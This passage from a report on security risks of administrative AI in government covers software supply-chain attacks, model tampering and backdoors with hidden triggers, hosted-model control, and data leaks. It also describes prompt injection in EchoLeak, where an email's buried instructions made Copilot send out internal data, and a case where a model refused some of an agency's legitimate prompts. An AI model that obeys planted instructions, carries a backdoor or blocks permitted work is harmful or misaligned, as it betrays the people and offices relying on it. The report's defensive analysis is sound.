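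A month later the FBI issued its own warning, *Chinese Government-Mandated Tax Software Contains Malware, Enabling Backdoor Access* (2020). According to the warning, China authorised only two providers of this software, Aisino and Baiwang, and foreign companies had to use one of them. An American drug company had found malware in Baiwang's version in April 2019. Both providers worked under a state-owned body with links to the Chinese military's signals intelligence arm. In August the FBI added in *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures Associated with Malware within Chinese Government-Mandated Tax Software* (2020) that neither provider had made a statement acknowledging the compromise, and it judged the silent clean-up to be an effort to hide capabilities.

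This is good evidence of a hidden access route but weak evidence about who wanted it. Trustwave said it did not know the malware's scope, its purpose or who was behind it, or whether Aisino and Chenkuo had taken part willingly. It also knew of no attack that had used the malware. The FBI reported only "at least two Western companies" as affected, although every company in China that had to install the software may have been exposed. Earlier variants date from December 2016, so the malware may have gone unnoticed for more than three years, or may have sat unused for most of that time. Nobody has published a figure for losses. The known victims were businesses, but one was a government supplier, and malware like this could reach an agency through such a supplier even if the agency had never bought Chinese tax software.

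### XZ Utils and the helpful stranger

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. Several popular versions of Linux, the operating system on which many servers run, load part of it when someone logs in remotely. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it as a hobby.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. The next spring, other accounts began complaining about how slowly Collin worked and urging him to hand over the project. When Collin mentioned his long-term mental health problems, one of them offered sympathy and again suggested he hand it over. The accounts' email addresses appeared almost nowhere else on the internet, and according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the people behind them were probably invented to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. By the end of 2022 Jia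 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

The attack came on 24 February 2024, in a release containing an implant that would have let the attacker run commands on an affected server without logging in. The project's source code was public, so the attacker hid most of the implant in test data, which reviewers had little reason to examine. The piece that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public source.

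Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor while investigating why his logins were taking about half a second longer than before. He published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), in which he wrote "I am *not* a security researcher". The altered versions had by then mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux, but one of the suspicious accounts had been pressing Debian, a major Linux edition, to adopt the newest version, and Jia Tan had asked Ubuntu to do the same the day before Freund's warning.

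Freund reported no victims. The cleanup fell to volunteers and Linux companies, who withdrew the releases, and Debian even rebuilt the machines on which it prepares its software. The timeline does not establish who was behind the name Jia Tan. More than two years of patient, useful work looks like something an intelligence service would fund, but that is a guess based on the style of the operation, and much weaker than the evidence against Russia in the first two cases.

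### What the cases have in common

People outside IT and accounts departments had little reason to think about a network monitor, tax software or a compression tool, but each ran in a very large number of places, often with high privileges. An attacker choosing a supplier for its reach would pick products like these, and administrative AI has the same profile.

In three of the four cases, the harmful file was signed or came from a legitimate publisher. SolarWinds signed the altered Orion, and Chenkuo signed GoldenSpy. In the XZ case, the attacker was a legitimate publisher, a problem that Feross Aboukhadijeh, founder of the security company Socket, described to Duo as "super challenging". Liguori (2024), replying to Freund on the same mailing list, warned against using the project's older packages as well, since the attacker clearly held the signing key. A signature proves where a file came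 from, but not that the sender was honest or that nobody tampered with the file before it was signed.

The third pattern, broad access followed by selective use, fits some cases better than others. It describes SolarWinds very well, and the XZ implant would have worked the same way, since it responded only to its owner's commands. The NotPetya attackers collected the information they needed to choose victims individually, but then released malware that spread indiscriminately. In the GoldenSpy case, outsiders do not know whether the access was ever used.

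Customers' checks on their suppliers did little to expose these attacks. FireEye followed up a stray phone registration, Trustwave was already searching one client's network for threats, Freund looked into an annoying delay, and in Ukraine the attackers revealed themselves. Such attacks may be less rare than they appear, because the known cases include only those that someone happened to find or that caused obvious damage. They aren't necessarily common, though, since three of the four took months or years to prepare, and the SVR used ordinary password guessing alongside its most elaborate tool.

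### Altered software and altered models

None of these cases involved an AI model, but much of an AI product is ordinary software, including the chat window, the search tool, the connections to other systems, and many open-source components that the supplier did not write. Tampering with any of these would be an ordinary software supply-chain compromise. This is probably the most likely kind of supply-chain compromise to affect administrative AI, because it gives the attacker control of machines and access to files, as the Orion compromise did for the SVR. An altered model on its own produces only text, or requests that the surrounding software may or may not carry out.

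A model consists of very large files of numbers, its parameters. An attacker who broke into a developer's storage could replace those files with altered ones, and the software that runs the model would load them as usual. This resembles a tampered software update. Some older file formats make the resemblance exact, because they allow a model file to contain code that runs when a computer opens it. The same defence also works. If the developer signs the files at the end of training, and the computer that loads them refuses any file that fails the signature check, files swapped in storage or in transit will be rejected.

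An agency that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines can do that check itself, but most agencies never handle the files and have to trust the supplier to do it.

Signing protects a model only against later tampering. SolarWinds unknowingly signed Orion after intruders had changed it, and a developer could likewise sign a model without knowing that someone had planted bad examples in its training data or added an extra round of training. A dishonest employee with authority to release the model could also tamper with it and then sign it, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils.

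Suspected tampering is easier to investigate in software than in an AI model. ESET compared a tampered M.E.Doc component with a clean one and found an additional block of code, which its analysts could read to learn what the attackers were able to do. Anybody could compare the packaged release of XZ with the public source. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

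Billions of numbers determine what an AI model does, and there is no readable source code or document showing what each one is for. A developer can compare two versions number by number, but ordinary further training changes a large share of the numbers, so a long list of differences is normal and gives almost no indication of whether any change was malicious.

A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training data, training program and settings. In principle, a developer could repeat the training from these and compare the results, as SolarWinds does with its builds. But large training runs rarely produce identical numbers twice, because tiny rounding differences between chips add up. Engineers can force exact repetition, but this usually slows the work. Retraining a leading model would also cost about as much as training it the first time. Repeating a small fine-tuning job on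 an agency's own past letters costs little enough to be a sensible precaution. It would expose tampering with the training process but not poisoned examples in the data, because the repeated run would learn from them again.

This contrast is easy to overstate, because hardly anybody reads ordinary software either. Thousands of organisations ran the altered Orion without looking inside it, and FireEye examined its code only when other leads had run out. ESET said it could not verify that M.E.Doc, whose full installation was about 1.5 gigabytes, contained no other implants. Still, readable code lets experts largely determine whether a program has been tampered with once they have a reason to check.

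During the clean-up after the Orion discovery, CISA could sort networks into those that had never had the harmful file, those that had it but showed no sign of further activity, and those where the intruders had gone further, and it gave each group different instructions. An agency that suspected its AI model had been tampered with could run thousands of test questions through it, find nothing, and still not know whether its suspicion was right. The XZ implant lay idle until its owner sent a command, and a model can similarly contain hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Security specialists call both of these backdoors. Researchers have trained such behaviour into models in experiments. Testers who do not know the cue may never trigger it, and there is no extra block of code to find.

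The agency could go back to an earlier version of the model if it or the supplier had kept one and someone could tell when the tampering began. Some Orion customers escaped because they had not installed the update or had kept the server off the internet. Such luck would help less here, because a supplier that changes a model in its own data centre changes it for every customer using that version. The supplier can also replace a bad version for all of them at once, as M.E.Doc's developers seem to have done by accident on 17 May 2017.

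## AI suppliers and shared platforms

Agencies mostly buy their AI assistants from the same few companies, which usually run the models themselves. A fault at one supplier can therefore reach many offices on the same day, whether an intruder or the supplier caused it.

### Who can change a hosted model

An agency has its own copy of ordinary installed software and can decline updates, but it has no copy of a hosted model. The supplier can replace the model, rewrite the product's standing instructions or tighten the filters without changing the chat window that staff see. Suppliers often let customers stay on a named version for a while, but they still run that version and decide when to retire it.

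In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Nothing in the court record suggests malice, but the agency could not do some of its work until Anthropic changed the arrangement.

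The same order describes a setup that takes this power away from the supplier. On Pentagon systems, Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or its main contractor. It cannot then alter the model, shut it down or see what officials type. Any change requires a new model, which the department and the cloud companies test before approving. An Anthropic executive gave this account, but the government did not dispute it. However, a frozen model's knowledge goes out of date, and any flaw remains until the customer approves a replacement.

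### What an intruder could reach

Buyers seldom see much of the supply chain behind their AI tools. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, reports a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, in which 14 respondents (78 per cent) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The sample is small, but all the respondents were taking part in a workshop on the subject, so they probably know more than most buyers do.

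An intruder who tampered with a model at its developer would reach the most customers, because everyone using that version would receive its answers. The developer's ordinary servers might be a better target for a spy. If those servers store customers' conversations, an intruder could read what officials at many agencies had typed without touching the model.

The cloud host may hold more, including the files that an assistant searches, the login system and models from several developers. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft and the US government linked to China obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge logins to email accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated and found that the hackers had got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed first, because it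 had paid for more detailed logs.

A reseller's access to an agency's account depends on the permissions the agency has left in place. Some resellers only send bills, while others keep administrator rights. Microsoft said in 2021 that the group behind the SolarWinds attack had targeted more than 140 resellers and service providers and might have compromised as many as 14.

On a shared government platform, an intruder with administrator rights could read conversations from every agency, change the standing instructions for all of them or switch the service off. GSA's platform, USAi, was still a modest target in the spring of 2026 because few staff used it, but it becomes more valuable to attackers as the agencies on its waiting list join.

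The remaining layer is the open-source component, which an agency may not know it has. Attackers compromised a widely used one in 2026.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free program that lets developers connect an application once and then send requests to hundreds of AI models from different companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers who had got into the project's account on PyPI, the main public library of Python code, published altered versions of the program. According to NHS England, which sent a warning to health organisations, the altered versions appeared at 10:39 UTC and PyPI blocked them at 13:38.

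The malicious LiteLLM packages were available for only three hours, but they could steal passwords and access keys from any machine that had installed them, and they could survive a restart. In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) cited researchers who thought the attack might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of the automated pipelines that build and release software. The number of organisations actually robbed is probably lower. The OECD, which keeps a public log of AI incidents, recorded the attack as one that had caused actual harm (*Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026)).

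It is unclear how many of the 2,500 were government bodies, and NHS England's alert was a precaution that did not report any hospital losing data. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* linked the attack to the hacking group TeamPCP. Five days earlier, the group had compromised Trivy, which organisations use to scan their software for security flaws. The case is good evidence of how widely an attack on one AI component can spread, but it does not show that a foreign state was involved.

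Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, was breached in 2026. Former officials and security experts then warned that ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*).

### How well the leading developers protect themselves

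On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. The reviews used a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that rates how well a developer protects its model's weights (its parameters) against theft and tampering. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs, but reliably stopping a government's hackers takes level 4 or 5.

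*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should make them. Reuters could not verify the report.

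Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because outside reviewers can miss defences as well as weaknesses. But Anthropic had conceded the main point in its August risk report, where it described state attackers who chain together unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no leading developer could stop them.

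EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating is about the companies. It gives little direct information about the security of an agency's files. A thief who copies a model does not get the letters that a caseworker pasted into it, which may be stored on different machines under different controls. But the thief could search the stolen model at leisure for weaknesses that the agency's copy shares. Secretly altering the model would be harder than copying it, because the intruder would have to change the version that the company releases and get it past the company's tests.

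### Foreign engineers and foreign models

Foreign spies may also be able to reach government systems through a supplier's staff. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers had no direct access, so they gave instructions to American "digital escorts" with security clearances, who entered the commands. ProPublica found that many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Within days Microsoft said it would stop using China-based engineers for the department's cloud, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review.

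ProPublica then reported that Microsoft had used foreign engineers, including some in China, on the cloud service that serves civilian agencies such as the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. This matters more for administrative AI, because office assistants run on the same kind of service. ProPublica did not show that any engineer had misused the arrangement, but it had lasted for years, and detecting any misuse would have depended on the escorts.

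Models from foreign developers raise separate worries about where data goes and how the model was trained. When an official uses the app of a Chinese company such as DeepSeek, the prompts go to servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 for reasons of this kind. An agency that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines sends nothing abroad, but it still has to trust the training. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code up to 50 per cent more often when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage.

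For governments outside the United States, the leading American suppliers are foreign as well. British departments depend on Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and a dispute with Washington could affect what those companies are allowed to provide.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has also treated a domestic AI company as the danger. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use an emergency law to compel it to supply the model without limits. It is hard to reconcile labeling a company a danger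 with treating it as indispensable.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed his department to apply the label and said that no military contractor could do business with the company.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In his account, the department would be running a black box that was controlled by a hostile company and might hide biases or backdoors. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a milder case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that a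 company which reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology creates uncertainty that the military cannot plan around.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic's public criticism made the company untrustworthy. Lin held that the law in her case covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic about a contract the day after the formal designation, saying "I think we are very close here." The department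 remained free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's position (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary had acted within his powers because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined his opinion, had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply-chain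 risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

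The two rulings concern different laws, so both could stand. The judges in Washington also gave the government much more room to act on a suspicion. Their concern about unpredictable black boxes would apply to every AI company, and so would Lin's remark that many defence suppliers could add unwanted functions to their systems undetected. Anthropic stood out because of the quarrel, and the California record contains no evidence that the company had ever tampered with a model.

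Michael's argument fits a civilian office better than it fits the Pentagon. Anthropic has no way to reach its model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. On an ordinary hosted service, the supplier runs the model and so has the power Michael feared. A foreign state could exploit that power through an intruder or a recruited employee with the right access, even if the company itself were loyal.

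### One point of failure or many

The February 2026 ban was an unplanned test of how concentration works. GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi with one alert, and all the agencies on the platform lost access at once. If someone had corrupted those models, the same speed would have protected them all. Agencies with their own arrangements had more work to do. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies" and look for alternatives, and part of the Energy Department had to pause work that used Claude.

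A central platform is also easier to defend. A small town council cannot carry out a review as thorough as the year-long one the State Department gave its chatbot, but a central team can. After the LiteLLM attack, every organisation had to find out whether it had installed an altered version during those three hours. A team that already knew what was on its platform could answer for all its customers at once.

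Using several suppliers helps more against sabotage than against espionage. If an agency can switch between three suppliers, a saboteur has to disable all three to stop its work. But if the agency sends its files to all three, a spy needs to break into only the least secure one. If each agency instead uses one supplier, and different agencies choose different ones, a single theft affects fewer agencies. Each agency then has to do its own checks, though, and some will do them badly.

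Having several suppliers can also give less protection than it appears to. The models on USAi come from rival companies but share one platform. Two agencies that use competing models may depend on the same cloud host. LiteLLM became popular partly because it lets developers switch easily between AI companies, which reduces their dependence on any one company but makes them all depend on LiteLLM.

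Without a shared platform, most offices would probably use a mix of unvetted tools, including chatbots on personal phones. A few well-defended platforms, each with more than one model, seem like the better choice, even though a successful break-in would do more damage.

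## How data can leak from administrative AI tools

What a foreign intelligence service would gain by breaking into an AI platform depends on what the platform stores. An AI office assistant typically holds prompts, uploaded files, the documents it searches, logs, and credentials for other software.

### What a spy could learn from each store

Like the CIA analysts' searches, prompts can reveal an office's interests and blind spots, often weeks before anyone writes a formal paper. An official who asks for the best arguments against a tariff cut may work for a minister who is considering one. She may instead be preparing for a question in parliament about a cut that nobody intends to make, so a spy who reads one prompt without its context can easily misread it.

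When an official uploads a bid to get a summary or ask about page 12, the tool receives the whole document, so a thief gets the full bid as well as her request. If the tool keeps uploads with the chat history, a copy may remain there after she deletes the file from her own folder.

The retrieval store, the documents that the tool searches, is usually the largest of the five. It can include files that nobody has opened for years. Many products also build an index of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each passage's meaning. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University recovered 92 per cent of short passages word for word from their embeddings alone. The passages were only a couple of dozen words long, but an index still deserves the same protection as the documents behind it.

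Logs record who asked what, when they asked it, and what the tool answered. The names and dates make logs more useful to a spy than prompts alone, because they show which office suddenly began asking about a subject. The supplier may also hold a copy, and whether the agency can have it deleted depends partly on whether the contract counts logs as government data.

An assistant needs credentials to read a calendar or update a case file in another system. It usually uses an access token, a string of characters that the other system accepts in place of a password. The token contains no government information, but a thief who copies it can often use it until it expires or somebody cancels it. The second login check that South Korea and the United States both adopted after earlier break-ins often does not help, because the official already passed it when she connected the tool.

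### The mosaic effect

Staff can follow every rule about sensitive documents and still disclose a plan through the mosaic effect, in which combining individually harmless records reveals something sensitive.

Suppose a ministry plans to announce in June that it is moving its pensions office from Northport to Eastvale, two invented towns. In March, an official asks the ministry's AI assistant for the cheapest way to get four people to Eastvale every second Tuesday. A personnel officer asks it to polish an advertisement for a building manager, "location to be confirmed", and to say how much notice staff must get before their workplace changes. Someone in procurement asks whether a ten-year lease on space for 140 desks needs an open tender. Each question seems harmless alone, but anyone who read them all could work out where the office was going and about how many jobs were going with it. That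 would be useful to landlords in Eastvale, and a foreign intelligence service could read similar questions for signs of a coming trade negotiation or an embassy closure.

American agencies have used this argument since the 1970s to justify withholding innocuous documents requested under freedom-of-information law. The legal scholar David Pozen complained in 2005 that courts accepted it too readily, since an agency can claim that almost any document might help somebody piece together a secret. The argument calls for the same caution when applied to chatbot logs, because no public case shows a foreign service reconstructing a plan from them, and most of what they contain would be useless to it. The nearest real example is the fear that China could identify CIA officers because their names were missing from the stolen OPM files.

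Still, a shared assistant makes the work much easier. A spy after the Eastvale plan would once have had to get into the travel, personnel and procurement systems separately and have someone read it all. Now one log holds the questions in date order, and a language model can read them. The Interior Department's rule that staff should judge each document's sensitivity does not help much, because no single document in the example is sensitive.

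### Staff who use public chatbots

Only two of the best-known cases of AI tools exposing data, Salesloft Drift and Binance, were thefts by hackers. EchoLeak was a flaw that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. Governments restricted DeepSeek as a precaution. At CISA, a senior official gave documents to a chatbot himself.

On 27 January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. None was classified, but they were marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, blocked ChatGPT for most employees, and that Gottumukkala had personally asked for an exception soon after he arrived in May 2025. Security monitors raised several alerts in the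 first week of August. Senior officials then reviewed the possible damage, but their conclusions were unclear.

CISA disputed parts of this. Its spokeswoman said that Gottumukkala had permission, that his use was "short-term and limited", and that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July. If that date is right, the August alerts either came weeks late or concerned something else. In a letter of 5 February, Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked for copies of the documents and the full findings of the review. He also asked whether anybody had asked OpenAI to remove the documents.

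The documents went to OpenAI, an American company, and no evidence suggests that they went any further. Removing them matters because a foreign service could still reach them by breaking into OpenAI or the user's account for as long as OpenAI kept them. TechRepublic also warned that OpenAI may use what people upload to the public version to improve its answers to others. This is probably the smaller worry, since models seldom repeat a document that appeared only once in their training, though the agency would have no good way to check.

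The CISA uploads came to light partly because monitoring detected them. Office network monitoring does not detect an official typing the same text into her own phone, and many of the British civil servants who told Re:State that they used unofficial tools probably triggered no alerts. Similar leaks happened before chatbots. In 2017 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that web searches were returning text that staff at the oil company Statoil had pasted into a free translation website.

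### Storage under a foreign government's law

If officials use a foreign company's app, the authorities in that company's country may be able to obtain their prompts. DeepSeek, for example, stores users' data in China. For that reason, Texas, Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government devices within weeks of its sudden rise in popularity in January 2025, and several South Korean ministries blocked it.

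These governments acted on what Chinese law allows, without public evidence that Chinese intelligence had read an official's prompts. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but gave no proof.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch, but it is not known whether anyone else had found it first. In April South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, without their consent, to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Neither finding involves an intelligence service, but any country's spies could have read the open database without relying on Chinese law to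 get access.

A ban on official devices does not cover officials' personal phones, and it deals with only one country. For a French or British ministry, American suppliers raise the same legal question. A 2018 American law lets the authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. American demands usually go through a court, and a ministry may reasonably trust an ally more than a rival, but that is a political judgement the ministry still has to make wherever the data is stored.

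### Stolen credentials and Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, hackers stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft, which owns Drift, held the access tokens that connected each customer's chatbot to the customer's other software, chiefly Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support requests. The hackers stole these tokens and could use them to enter customers' Salesforce accounts as though they were Drift, without having to trick the chatbot.

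*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August and attributes none of them to a flaw in Salesforce. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The hackers mainly wanted more credentials, and they searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys. They also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

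Cloudflare (2025), an American internet security company, reported that the hackers entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent two days learning how its support system worked. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then tried to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare could reconstruct it from the remaining logs. Cloudflare never asks customers to put secrets in support requests, but some had done so anyway, and its staff found 104 Cloudflare access tokens in the stolen text. They replaced every token and saw no sign of misuse.

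Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August, six days after the theft. Salesloft had announced a security issue in Drift on the 20th and asked customers to reconnect the app, but Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that the announcement did not mention stolen tokens. An agency in the same position would have gone most of a week without knowing that the text of its complaints inbox had been stolen.

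Google had not identified the hackers, and the investigators judged them opportunistic, so this is not evidence of a state operation. The theft also did not depend on AI, because any program with the same tokens would have leaked the same records. It is relevant to administrative AI because an assistant becomes more useful with every system it can reach, which gives agencies a reason to keep adding tokens. Cloudflare advised giving each connected product only the access it needs. A chatbot that greets website visitors probably did not need to read every support case.

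### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

Unlike the Drift hackers, who first had to steal something, an attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, just by sending an email.

Microsoft's Copilot, which 20,000 British civil servants tried in the government's trial, can read the emails and files that its user can read. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking message with instructions for the assistant buried in the text. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that message along with internal documents, it could follow the instructions and send internal information to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had several protections against this sort of attack, and according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the researchers got past all of them.

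Aim reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. That is reasonably reassuring because Microsoft runs the servers, though a victim would have noticed at most a broken image or link.

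Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from an AI system in real use. This slightly overstates the case, since only researchers are known to have done it. The attack may not have been very new either. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described it as an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. In his view, the danger arises whenever one system combines access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads a complaints inbox and an agency's case files already has the first two. Whether it has the third depends on how carefully its routes to the outside have been closed off.

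Aim's researchers thought that an outsider's email should never be able to access privileged data. That is difficult because people want an assistant that reads both outside email and internal files. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from reading external messages in some settings, but acknowledge that the tool may then miss relevant information.

### The theft from Binance

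The closest public parallel to a foreign state hijacking a government's AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a private cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). North Korea rejected the accusation (The Korea Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack*, 2026).

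*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's own account of the theft, published on 3 November. In September a fake recruiter interviewed a Binance software engineer and had him download an "assignment", which put malware on his work computer. On 20 October the hackers went from that computer into one of Binance's internal AI tools and used the tool to compromise the machines of two colleagues who worked on the company's wallets. One of those machines held a credential for deploying software, which the hackers used nine days later to start emptying the wallets.

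Neither Muncaster nor The Korea Times explains what the AI tool was for or how the hackers used it against the two colleagues. The hackers may have manipulated a model with planted instructions, or they may have used permissions the tool already had. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which makes the second explanation slightly more likely.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the hack. The hackers' other methods, such as a fake recruiter and a malicious file, were old and didn't require an AI model. He said it was the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. In the earlier Salesloft Drift hack, the hackers used the chatbot's keys but not the chatbot itself.

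Segal also noticed that an engineer who downloads malware during a secret job interview has a good reason not to report it. A civil servant who has pasted a draft contract into a forbidden chatbot has a similar reason to stay silent. Segal recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish people who report such mistakes, which agencies could do at almost no cost.

The parallel is limited because the thieves wanted money, and few government offices hold anything a hacker can spend. A caseworker's drafting assistant also cannot control her colleagues' computers. The tools that government programmers and IT staff use are a closer match, because some of them need to run code or change settings on other machines.

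### How much of the exposure is new

Much of what an office assistant can leak was already badly protected. Copilot answers from files that its user has permission to open. If a ministry has left a folder of disciplinary letters open to all 8,000 of its staff, any of them could have read the letters before Copilot arrived, but few would have known the folder was there. An assistant that searches every file its user can open removes that accidental protection. In the Australian government's 2024 trial, Copilot turned up sensitive documents that staff had not classified or stored properly.

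A spy who logs in with a stolen password gains the same advantage, though nobody seems to have measured how much time it saves a real intruder. The remedy, also old, is the tedious work of reviewing permissions and removing access that people do not need.

Even if an agency did all that perfectly, some exposure would remain that older office software did not create. Prompts and chat logs would still reveal more than search histories did, and a stranger could still try to give an assistant instructions through the text it reads. Tidying the folders would have reduced what an EchoLeak attacker could take, but he could still have taken whatever the employee properly needed for her job, without logging in. Planting instructions in text is the clearest case of AI giving attackers a new way in, but it is also the route with the least evidence of actual use, since no government has publicly reported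 losing data through it.

AI tools can also reduce exposure. The Department of Homeland Security's chatbot, DHSChat, keeps staff prompts inside federal networks, so officials who use it instead of a public chatbot avoid uploads like Gottumukkala's. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer at once, including those who would have taken months to install an update.

For now, AI probably increases the danger more by making old mistakes easier to exploit than by creating new openings. Salesloft Drift and Binance, the two real thefts, both began with ordinary hacking and were worse because a connected tool had broad access. This may change as agencies give assistants permission to act. If an assistant can update case files as well as read them, a thief with its token can change what the next caseworker reads instead of only copying the files.

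## Poisoned training and fine-tuning data

An attacker who wants to change what caseworkers read can tamper with a model's training data instead of the files it searches. Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the model learns something its owner did not intend.

### How poisoning works

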